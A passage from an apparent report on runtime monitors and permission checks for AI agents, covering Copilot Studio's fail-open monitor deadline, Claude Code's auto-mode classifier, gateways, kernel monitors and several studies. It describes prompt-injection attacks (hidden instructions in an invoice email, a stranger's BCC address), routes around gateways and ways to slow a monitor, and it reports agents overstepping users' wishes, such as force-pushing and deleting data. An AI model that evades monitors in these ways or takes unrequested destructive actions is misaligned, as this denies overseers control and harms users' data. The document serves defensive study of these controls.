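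This saving weakens security. If the classifier gives an attack a probability below 0.33, the call runs without the judge examining it, so a better judge would not help. The thresholds therefore determine which of the classifier's mistakes the judge can correct.

### Execute, ask or refuse

Many calls are neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden, so the volume policy refers some of them to a person. Safety Sentry, a small model trained by Chen and colleagues, assigns every step one of three verdicts. "Execute" is for calls with limited consequences, such as searching records or updating a single ticket. "Ask" is for calls that may be fine but are incomplete or ambiguous, such as a payment with no amount or a file name that matches two files. "Refuse" is for calls that should not run whatever the user wants, such as destroying audit records.

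The model reads the user's request, the steps so far and the proposed call. It can also read notes about the user's preferences, so the same routine edit may run for one person and need confirmation for another.

On 1,436 test steps, Safety Sentry gave the correct verdict 91.0% of the time. It returned "ask" for 5.1% of the steps that should have been "execute", and "execute" for 5.0% of those that should have been "ask". It correctly returned "refuse" for 92.7% of the steps that called for it. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.7% overall. But Safety Sentry was trained on 7,767 steps labelled under the same scheme, while the other models were given only instructions, so a gap is unsurprising. On an email service excluded from its training, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85.4%, and it returned "ask" for 16.5% of the steps that should have been "execute".

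An agent that waits for Safety Sentry at every step takes about 680 steps an hour. If all of them were harmless, at a rate of 5.1% it would ask its user about 34 needless questions an hour. The test steps were probably harder than everyday work, so the real number may be lower. Even so, needless questions add to users' habit of approving without reading.

A company can adjust how often Safety Sentry asks without retraining it. Unless "refuse" is the most likely verdict, the software computes:

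execute share = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

It executes the step only if this share reaches a threshold. Chen and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system best balanced the two kinds of error. Changing the threshold does not affect refusals.

Safety Sentry takes 1.57 seconds per step. Llama Guard 3, a model that only labels text as safe or unsafe, took 0.15 seconds on the same graphics processor. Much of the difference is probably because Safety Sentry writes longer answers. It writes 78 tokens on average, including a reason and any question for the user, while Llama Guard 3 writes three. The main accuracy comparison did not include Llama Guard 3, so it is unclear how much accuracy the extra time adds.

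The next table scales the published delays to 100 calls. The teams measured them on different hardware and with different calls, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Check | Delay per call | Delay over 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 8.3 milliseconds (median) | About 1 second |
| Agent-Sentry, with the judge on 3.1% of calls | About 0.04 seconds (average) | About 4 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 seconds | 15 seconds |
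| Agent-Sentry's judge on every call | 1.2 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 seconds | 157 seconds |

The agent in the Safety Sentry test would itself need 375 seconds for 100 steps. A 157-second delay is acceptable for work that runs overnight, but a user waiting for the result would notice it.

### Rules that look up the facts

The volume policy can distinguish a test volume from a live one because it uses the company's register. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested fixed checks of this type on a customer service agent for a simulated airline. The checks prevented forbidden actions and also helped the agent complete more of its tasks.

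The airline's tools carry out any properly formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. If a customer talks the agent into cancelling a booking against the rules, the tool cancels it without an error and the agent reports success. In 78% of the failures that occurred without checks, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

The team added four checks that run before a tool changes anything. They test whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the rules, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before editing it. None of the checks uses an AI model; each reads the booking data and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason.

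An agent running on GPT-4o mini, an older low-cost model, attempted each of 50 tasks five times with the checks and five times without. Its success rate rose from 29.6% without the checks (74 of 250 attempts) to 42.0% with them (105 of 250). With 15 new attempts per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The agent also became more consistent, as its estimated chance of succeeding at a task in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

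The checks help because a forbidden change spoils the booking record, which the benchmark uses to score the attempt. When a check rejects the change, the record stays intact and the agent can try something else. On the 26 tasks where a check stepped in at least once, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Part of the gain may come from the reasons given with each rejection, which work as hints. The experiment did not separate the effect of these hints from the effect of blocking the changes.

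Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation check. An audit found that all 161 of its rejections were correct, but only 2 of the baggage check's 42 rejections were. A fixed rule is predictable, but if it is written wrongly, it produces the same error every time.

Reddy and colleagues also tested a stronger model, GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the checks. They ran this experiment only once, and the gain could be as small as 0.4 percentage points. Similar checks brought no benefit in a simulated shop whose tools already refuse forbidden requests.

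The airline result also shows how much hand-picking tasks can inflate a measured gain. On eight tasks selected because they often led to forbidden changes, the checks raised success by 30.0 percentage points, compared with 12.4 on all 50. The team wrote and tested its checks on the same 50 tasks, so even the 12.4-point gain may be somewhat larger than the gain on new tasks.

Blocking a call does not guarantee that the agent finishes the job. On one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. The checks also fail open, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but a company might want them to fail closed for a call that deletes customer data.

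### Actions that do not pass the gateway

A gateway blocks a tool call by not forwarding it, and it can log every call it receives. It cannot block or log actions that don't pass through it.

Suppose the agent repairing the login page asks to run a script called `fix_login.sh`. The gateway finds nothing wrong with the call and logs it. The script then opens its own connection to the cloud provider and deletes a volume. That request goes directly from the developer's machine to the provider, so the gateway can't apply its rules to it, and the log shows only the harmless-looking call to run the script. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in AEGIS, which does not cover calls made outside the software it is attached to.

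*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) aims to measure how much a control misses in this way. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. For example, an agent can call a tool over the network, start a background program that keeps running after the call has ended, or give a job to a scheduler to run later. The guardscope software first analyses a control's source code to predict which routes the control can check, then tests the control in operation.

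For the test, guardscope replays 15 fixed actions, which cover four of the routes. No model chooses the actions, so every run is the same. Meanwhile, a separate sensor in the operating system records what actually happens on the machine. Guardscope compares that record with the control's own log and gives each action one of three labels:

- "checked", if the control made a decision about it;
- "bypassed", if it took effect without a decision;
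- "prevented", if something outside the policy stopped it, such as a block on network traffic.

Before each run, guardscope also confirms that the control refuses an action it should refuse. Otherwise, a control that had not finished starting up would appear to miss everything.

The team ran the actions through Pi and OpenClaw, two applications for running agents. The controls included two gateways (Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the open-source agentgateway), Pi's own permission checks and rule engine, and ActPlane, which enforces rules inside the operating system.

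| Where the control sits | Tool calls over the network | Tool calls to a program on the same machine | Direct network connections | Direct access to files, programs and passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Gateway, with other network traffic blocked | Checked | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed |
| The same, with local tools also routed through the gateway | Checked | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
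| Inside the agent's application, with or without a gateway | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Operating system (ActPlane) | Bypassed | Bypassed | One of two checked | Checked |

A basic gateway therefore checked only one of the four groups of actions. Gateways were the most common type among the existing products that Toyoda and colleagues classified.

Adding a gateway to the application's own checks did not extend coverage. Together they checked all seven tool calls in the test and none of the other eight actions. The combination gives a company more detail about the calls it already checks, but leaves the direct connections and file changes unchecked.

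Blocking all network traffic that bypasses the gateway is a simple improvement, because a script on the agent's machine then cannot contact a cloud provider directly. This would have stopped a direct request like the one at PocketOS, or forced it through the gateway. It is easier to do on a server that only runs agents than on a developer's laptop, where many other programs need the internet.

These results don't show whether the controls make good decisions. A gateway that allowed every call would still get the label "checked" for each one. The findings for the other 11 routes come from analysis rather than tests. According to that analysis, gateways and checks inside the application completely miss five of the 15 routes, including background programs and scheduled jobs.

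### What the operating system adds

Programs need the kernel, the central part of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. A monitor in the kernel can therefore cover actions that don't appear in any tool call. On Linux, many of these monitors use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. Such a monitor could record each local file that `fix_login.sh` deletes.

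Some of these monitors can also block actions. In the guardscope test, ActPlane killed a forbidden program as it started. It checked seven of the eight actions that the application and the gateway had missed, but none of the seven tool calls. ActPlane, the application and the gateway would together cover 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not test them together.

The remaining action was a network message of a type that ActPlane's hooks do not cover. Hooks are the points in the kernel where a monitor attaches its programs. In principle, a monitor in the kernel could check 13 of the 15 routes in every case, and a fourteenth, scheduled jobs, in some cases, but an actual product checks only the events its developers have written hooks for.

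A kernel monitor also has less information about each action. It may record that a program opened `/data/r.txt`, but not which tool call caused this or what the user had asked for. It also records the activity of every other program on the machine, which makes the agent's actions harder to find.

Installation can be awkward too. A company has to put the monitor on every machine where agents run, while one gateway can serve many machines. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions its team reports trying.

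Rules in the kernel therefore work best when they do not depend on the agent's task. "No agent may read the folder with the company's passwords" works well because it applies to every task, whereas "Delete only old test volumes" works poorly because the kernel has no list of which volumes are old. An investigator who wants to know why a file disappeared can find the program and the time in the kernel's record, but the tool call and its arguments are in the gateway's log. The investigator has to match the two, which is much easier if both systems' clocks agree.

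## A one-second deadline for the monitor in Microsoft Copilot Studio

AEGIS can hold a tool call for up to five minutes while it waits for a person to decide. Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product for building agents with little or no programming, gives an outside monitor one second to respond. When Microsoft introduced this check in September 2025, an agent went ahead if its monitor missed the deadline. Administrators can now make the agent stop instead, but the default is still to go ahead.

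The monitor can be Microsoft Defender (the company's own security software), another company's product, or a program the customer has written. Copilot Studio calls the monitor only for agents in which an AI model picks the tools, not for "classic" agents, which follow conversation flows that a person designed.

### What the monitor receives

Whenever the agent is about to use a tool, Copilot Studio sends a request to the monitor and waits for the answer. In an example from Microsoft's guide for developers, a user has asked an agent to email a customer:

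| What the monitor receives | In the example |
|---|---|
| The user's latest message | A request to email the customer |
| Recent chat history | The agent asks which customer, and the user names John Doe |
| The agent's reason for choosing the tool | The user wants to notify a customer |
| Results from earlier tools | John Doe's email address |
| The tool's name, description and parameters | "Send email", with fields for the recipient and for hidden copies (BCC) |
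| The input values | John Doe's address, and a stranger's address in the BCC field |
| Identifiers | Codes for the agent, the user, their organisation and the conversation |

The BCC address is the only sign of the attack. The agent's stated reason is innocent, so a monitor that relied on it would let the email through. A fixed rule against outside addresses in the BCC field would catch the attack.

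The customer cannot choose which of these details to send. Microsoft warned at launch that some providers may store or process the data outside the customer's region. A company that connects a monitor to prevent leaks therefore also has to trust the provider with its chats.

The monitor returns a true-or-false field called `blockAction` and can add a reason. If the field is false, the tool runs and the user notices nothing. If it is true, the tool does not run and, according to Microsoft's setup guide, the agent stops processing and tells the user that their message was blocked. A mistaken block is therefore more disruptive here than in the airline experiment, where the agent could try something else after each rejection.

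When Defender blocks a call, it also raises an alert for the company's security team. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that these alerts need a separate connection to Microsoft 365. Without it, Defender still blocks suspicious calls, but no alerts appear in its portal, and the team might not learn that someone is attacking the company's agents.

### When no verdict arrives

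In Microsoft's launch announcement, the only outcome given for a missed deadline was that the agent treats the action as approved and continues. By February 2026, Microsoft's setup guide included a setting called "Set error behavior", which applies when the monitor answers late or returns an error. The default, "Allow the agent to respond", makes the check fail open, while the alternative, "Block the query", makes it fail closed.

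So the default has stayed the same since launch, but administrators now have a choice. Microsoft probably added this option between September 2025 and February 2026 but does not seem to have announced a date. *What's new in Copilot Studio*, which lists notable changes up to May 2026, does not mention it.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when the monitor misses the deadline. A note in the setup guide still says the tool runs whenever a second passes without a decision, and a June 2026 version of the developer guide also treats every late answer as "allow". But Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, the documentation for a CrowdStrike monitor called AIDR, says Copilot Studio applies whichever option the administrator has chosen. Most likely, Microsoft added the setting without updating the older sentences. An administrator who needs the check to fail closed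 should test this, for example by connecting a dummy monitor that takes two seconds to answer and seeing whether the tool runs.

The feature may also change again. Microsoft planned to move it from public preview to general availability in June 2026, but *Copilot Studio* (Sanfilippo, 2026), an analyst's roadmap dated 28 June, still listed Defender's part as a preview.

### What late verdicts cost

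If 1% of verdicts arrive late, 1,000 out of 100,000 tool calls will run unchecked in a system that fails open, or be interrupted in one that fails closed.

Which is worse depends on how many of the late calls are dangerous. At the rate used earlier for illustration, 100 dangerous actions in a million, a million calls would produce 10,000 late verdicts, of which one would concern a dangerous action and 9,999 would concern harmless ones. Failing closed would stop that one dangerous action at the price of 9,999 needless interruptions. It is the better choice if:

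share of dangerous calls × harm from one dangerous call > share of harmless calls × cost of one interruption

The share of late verdicts does not appear in this formula because doubling it doubles both sides. A faster monitor therefore reduces the harm from either setting but does not change which one is better.

If an interruption costs $2 of someone's time, failing closed pays off once a typical dangerous call would do about $20,000 of damage. An agent that looks up opening hours, or drafts replies for a person to read and send, is unlikely to do that much damage in one call, so failing open suits it. An agent that pays suppliers, deletes storage volumes or emails customer records could easily do more. The break-even point is lower for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because more of its calls are likely to be dangerous.

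The formula assumes that dangerous calls are no more likely than harmless ones to get a late verdict, which is doubtful. A monitor built like Agent-Sentry settles the clear cases in milliseconds and spends over a second on the ambiguous ones, so the ambiguous calls would miss the deadline. An attacker might also pad a message with text to slow the monitor down. If dangerous calls were ten times as likely to get a late verdict, the break-even point in the example would fall to about $2,000.

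Late verdicts are also unlikely to be spread evenly over time. If the monitor's servers fail for an hour, all the agents that depend on it work unchecked for that hour under fail open, or stop under fail closed.

Even when delays are random, a longer job is more likely to hit one. If 1% of verdicts are late, an agent that makes 20 tool calls has about an 18% chance of at least one late verdict. Under fail closed, nearly one in five such jobs would stop partway through, which is a strong reason to fix a slow monitor before choosing that setting.

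Administrators configure the monitor for one environment (a group of agents and data that they manage together) or several at once. A company could therefore put its payment agents in an environment that fails closed and its question-answering agents in one that fails open. Microsoft doesn't describe a separate setting for each tool, so an agent that looks up invoices and pays them would have the same setting for both.

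### How a slow monitor becomes a logging system

If a monitor takes 1.2 seconds to reach each verdict and the system fails open, every verdict arrives after the tool has started. The monitor can still record each request or alert someone, but it can't block the action, even if the company installed it for that purpose.

The company might not notice, because every tool works and no user complains. If the system failed closed, the same fault would stop every agent at its first tool call, and the help desk would hear about it within minutes.

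The one-second limit has to cover the round trip to the monitor's servers as well as the analysis. Of the checks compared earlier, AEGIS and Llama Guard 3 would normally finish in time, while Agent-Sentry's judge and Safety Sentry usually would not. A monitor can also become too slow gradually, as a company adds agents or longer checks. Copilot Studio keeps audit logs of its exchanges with the monitor, and Microsoft suggests using them to evaluate the monitor's performance. The share of late verdicts would be a better first measure than the average response time.

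The monitor's developers can reduce the problem by giving the monitor its own, earlier deadline. For example, if the full analysis is unfinished after 0.8 seconds, the monitor could return "block" for a payment and "allow" for a search. Each tool would then have its own error behaviour, whatever the administrator has chosen in Copilot Studio. This would not help when the monitor is offline.

### An invoice with hidden instructions

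A January 2026 post by Microsoft's Defender researchers describes three attacks on Copilot Studio agents. The first targets a finance agent that starts work whenever an email arrives in a company's invoice mailbox. The agent can create payment records, send confirmations and search an uploaded file of finance policies.

1. An attacker sends an email that looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions to search the agent's files for sensitive information and email the results to the attacker.
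2. The agent's model treats the instructions as part of the job and adds a search and an email to its plan.
3. Before the search runs, Copilot Studio sends Defender the planned search, the results of earlier steps and details of the email that started the work.
4. Defender returns "block", so the search never runs.
5. Copilot Studio records the block in the agent's activity history, and the security team receives an alert.

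The attack needs two actions, and Defender would check each of them. If the first verdict came late and the system failed open, the search would run, but Defender would still check the email before the agent sent the results. The second check would have stronger evidence, because the request would show sensitive data going to an outside address. If 1% of verdicts were late, independently of each other, both would be late in only one in 10,000 attacks, but during an outage both would always be missing.

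Microsoft based the scenarios on observed and emerging attack techniques, but they illustrate how the product should work and are not test results. Microsoft says in the post that Defender evaluates the intent and destination of each action, but does not explain how it distinguishes the attacker's search from an ordinary question about finance policy. The post gives no detection rate, false positive rate or response time, and nobody outside Microsoft appears to have published these measurements for Defender's checks on Copilot Studio.

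The figures from other providers do not fill this gap. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* gives customers a test phrase that always triggers a block, and says the verdict should arrive within a second. The test can confirm that the connection works, but not that the monitor recognises a real attack or responds as quickly when analysing a long conversation.

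### What an allow-or-block verdict leaves out

The monitor has to allow or block the whole tool call. In the email example, it cannot delete the stranger's address and let the message go to John Doe. It also cannot ask a person about ambiguous steps, which Safety Sentry can do.

According to Pangea's documentation, if a rule is set to change the text of a call in Copilot Studio, AIDR only reports what it found and allows the call. A company that reused a masking rule from another system could therefore send out the card numbers it meant to hide. To prevent this, it would have to rewrite the rule to block the call.

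Copilot Studio also consults the monitor only before a tool runs, so the monitor doesn't check the tool's output when it arrives. The output can appear in the request sent to the monitor before the next tool call, and the monitor may then find a prompt injection in time to block the resulting action. But the request includes only recent messages and outputs, so it may omit an instruction that the agent read much earlier in a long job.

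If the agent replies to the user without using another tool, Copilot Studio sends no request. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, an attacker questions a public support chatbot to find out what tools and information it has. Defender blocks the tool calls that follow, but it cannot take back what the chatbot has already revealed in ordinary replies.

Some monitors don't use all the information they receive. AIDR analyses only the tool's name and input values, although Copilot Studio also sends it the conversation and earlier results. The name and input values are enough to find a suspicious BCC address, but for the invoice attack, AIDR would have to judge the search query without considering the email that prompted it.

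Microsoft has since built broader checks for agents that companies manage through Agent 365, its service for overseeing agents from different products. For these agents, a preview of Defender inspects user prompts, tool calls and tool responses, according to Microsoft. A monitor that sees tool responses can check them for hidden instructions as soon as they arrive, before the agent chooses its next tool.

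## An AI model that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a second AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The check fails closed, meaning that an action is blocked if the classifier doesn't return a decision, whereas Copilot Studio by default runs the tool when a monitor misses its deadline. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and began making it the default in August, after a study in which the classifier blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did.

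### Why people stop reading permission prompts

In Claude Code's older Manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. Nearly all of these actions are harmless. Someone who has approved forty test runs in an afternoon is likely to approve the next prompt without reading it, even if the action would delete a folder. Developers call this habit approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

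A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 100 in a million actions are dangerous, as in the earlier illustration, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of all actions. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and only 3% of individual permission requests, but people turn down plans for many reasons besides safety.

Users' efforts to avoid the permission prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips almost all permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python. A rule that allows every Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files and contact other machines.

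A more careful list of allowed commands still leaves many prompts. *Aegis OS* (2026) applied one to the logs of 52 real coding sessions with 28,087 tool calls. The list allowed edits inside the project and common development commands, but 28.5% of the calls would still have needed a prompt, an average of 154 per session. If each prompt took five seconds to check, as the paper's model assumes, a user would spend about 13 minutes per session answering them.

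### How auto mode handles a tool call

Claude Code takes each tool call through the following steps and stops at the first one that settles it:

1. It compares the call with the user's own rules, which can allow a call, forbid it or demand a prompt. In auto mode, it sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as the one for Python. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier.
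2. It lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without review. Most projects use version control, which keeps earlier versions, so the user can inspect and reverse an edit.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The classifier first answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
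4. If that answer is "block", the classifier receives the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully first. Its second answer decides.

Suppose the agent is fixing the login page. It can read the error log and edit the page's code without waiting for the classifier. When it runs the project's tests, the fast stage would normally allow the command. If it then tries to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy of the code, the fast stage should stop the command, and the reasoning stage would check whether the developer asked for it.

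Step 2 has exceptions. Edits to git's internal folder, shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings go to the classifier even inside the project, because they could cause code to run later or loosen the agent's permissions.

The two stages save computation in the same way as the text filters that start with a probe. Most calls need only one token of output, and because both stages receive nearly identical text, the second can reuse most of the first one's computation. The March version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code now either sends a separate classifier request to Claude Sonnet 5 or has Anthropic's servers review the action as part of the agent's own model request. A separate request adds a round trip before the action runs, but the documentation doesn't give the delay in seconds.

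The classifier works from written rules. In March it had more than twenty, against actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs, searching for passwords and skipping the review of shared code. The list has since grown much longer. One current rule covers deleting a stored resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name, as happened at PocketOS. The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor, so auto mode did not check its actions.

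The classifier checks these rules first, then checks what the user has authorised. It treats anything the agent has chosen for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches on the shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

A separate scan checks tool results for prompt injections, such as a web page with instructions for the agent to download and run a program. The scan finishes before the agent receives the result. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning and passes the text on. The agent may disregard the warning, but if it follows the hidden instruction, the classifier still has to approve the resulting command.

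### What the classifier does not receive

In March the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic deliberately doesn't show it anything the agent writes to the user, including the agent's reason for choosing a tool. Copilot Studio, by contrast, sends that reason to its monitor.

The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations because they could lead it to a wrong decision. An agent trying to delete a database might write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier, and the classifier might accept this claim. It does not receive tool results either, because an attacker's text usually enters through them. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address and the agent follows it, the classifier sees only the command to post the passwords, which is easy to recognise as something the user did not request.

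Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching dangerous actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to judge. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

One drawback is that the classifier often cannot tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels a computing job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. Agent-Sentry, which traces the source of every value, could tell these cases apart. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for better protection against injected text. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would also catch some cases that auto mode cannot, where the action looks harmless and only the reasoning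 shows that it isn't.

The classifier also has less information about code that the agent did not write. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier receives the script, because writing it was a tool call. But if the user asks the agent to run `make migrate`, which the project's own files define, the classifier receives only those two words.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval at all. The team's own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, reports the effects to an AI approver, and keeps the changes only if the approver allows them. When Caper replaced the classifier in Claude Code, harm fell to 6.9% of tasks.

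In one task, `make migrate` upgraded a database and also dropped three of its tables. Auto mode let the command run, but Caper blocked it because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the upgrade.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the rates for Anthropic's models may differ. A better model would still not have access to the tool's contents. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, auto mode did somewhat better, with harm in 14.8% of tasks compared with 19.7% without approval. However, the runs without approval used a different agent application.

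Caper also has limits. A typical approval takes 3.2 seconds, and the system has to cut off the network during the trial run because it cannot take back data that has already left the machine.

Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier more facts that software can check, but not the agent's account of them. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a shared copy of the code is public or private before the agent sends anything there. Both checks are small versions of the register lookup in the volume policy.

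### Agents that start other agents

An agent in Claude Code can hand part of its work to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. In that conversation, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never requested would look authorised.

The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the real user's messages are still available for comparison. It then reviews the subagent's actions like any others. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews all of its work, in case something the subagent read redirected it. If the classifier finds a problem at this stage, it only warns the first agent, which still receives the subagent's report. Blocking the report would not undo the actions the subagent has already taken.

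### After a block

The session continues after a block. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. The agent can then try something else, as the airline agent did after a rejected change.

This also gives an overeager agent more attempts, so auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts, the rate Anthropic reported in March, and its verdicts were independent, an agent would have a 43% chance of getting at least one dangerous action through in three attempts and an 84% chance in ten. Verdicts on similar commands are unlikely to be independent, so the real chances are probably lower, but they still rise with every attempt.

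The limit works only if someone is there to answer. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached the limit. According to the current documentation, if a run has no way to ask a person, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. This suits a company that wants its overnight jobs to finish, but it also means that a persistent agent no longer has to stop at the limit.

If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action. With server-side review, ten responses in a row without a verdict can stop the agent's turn.

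### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 1,000 generated attempts to send data to outsiders, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted while trying to help.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 generated attempts) |
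|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks. But it can only overturn blocks, so it can't catch dangerous actions that the fast stage allowed. It also allows some dangerous actions that the fast stage had blocked.

The 17% is uncertain because it corresponds to about 9 of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% is even less reliable because Anthropic tuned the fast stage on these same 52 actions, which would make its result look better than it would on new ones. The 6.6% corresponds to 3.4 actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs.

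The set is small because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. This may also bias it. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and they may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to force-push. In others, it treated a user's approval of one action as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

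Under the current documentation, a user consents to a dangerous action only by naming both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and a valid approval normally covers one action. It is unclear how far this rule has reduced the 17%, because a language model still has to apply it.

Consent is harder to judge when the request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the scope of the action or its risk was unclear. The version of auto mode available in April let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions.

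Step 2 was part of the reason. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, so the classifier never reviewed them. When the usual command for cleaning up old files was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had much the same effect. A user might be able to reverse such an edit later with version control, but only if they notice it.

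The classifier also did poorly on the other 160 actions. It blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so on these tasks a block was almost no evidence that an action was dangerous. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests and do not regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's. Because the requests were difficult, the 81% miss rate would be a poor estimate for ordinary work. The result still suggests that users should name the exact target when they ask an agent to delete something.

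### Why a block has to be cheap

Even at a false positive rate of 0.4%, most of the calls the model blocks are safe. The table below applies the March rates to the earlier example of a million calls, 100 of which are dangerous.

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls caught | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous calls missed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless calls blocked | About 85,000 | About 4,000 |
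| Share of blocks that are mistakes | 99.9% | 98% |

The reasoning stage lets through ten more dangerous calls but avoids about 81,000 mistaken blocks, roughly 7,800 for each extra dangerous call it lets through. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistaken block does.

At 3.75 seconds a step, an agent takes about 1,040 hours to make a million calls. If each of the 4,000 mistaken blocks adds one extra step, the agent loses about four hours. If it instead had to wait five minutes for a person to respond to each block, it would lose 333 hours, almost a third of its working time, and users would probably go back to skipping the checks. Anthropic makes the same argument for letting the agent continue after a denial.

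The limit of twenty blocks is a bigger problem for long jobs. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach it from false positives alone after about 5,000 calls on average, or a little over five hours if it never pauses. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes an agent that worked from ten at night until five in the morning. If such an agent hit the limit at three, it would wait until he woke up.

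The rate of mistaken blocks may be lower than 0.4% in practice. The payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a denial. At a rate of 0.4%, 89% of sessions with 540 calls, the average in the *Aegis OS* logs, would include at least one mistaken block. Gusto's sessions may be shorter, but the classifier has also changed since March.

Three blocks in a row rarely happen by chance. If mistakes were independent, the chance of any three given calls all being blocked in error would be about one in 16 million. Usually the agent is repeating itself, or the classifier lacks information about the company's systems and makes the same mistake each time. In the second case, an administrator can list the company's own servers and storage as trusted.

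### A comparison with 1,053 human reviewers

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

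| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. *Aegis OS* found an average of 154 prompts per session with a careful list of allowed commands, which is well over 50.

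Adding these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. If the testers had been equally likely to catch commands that the classifier allowed and commands that it blocked, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that it allowed. They caught 6, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

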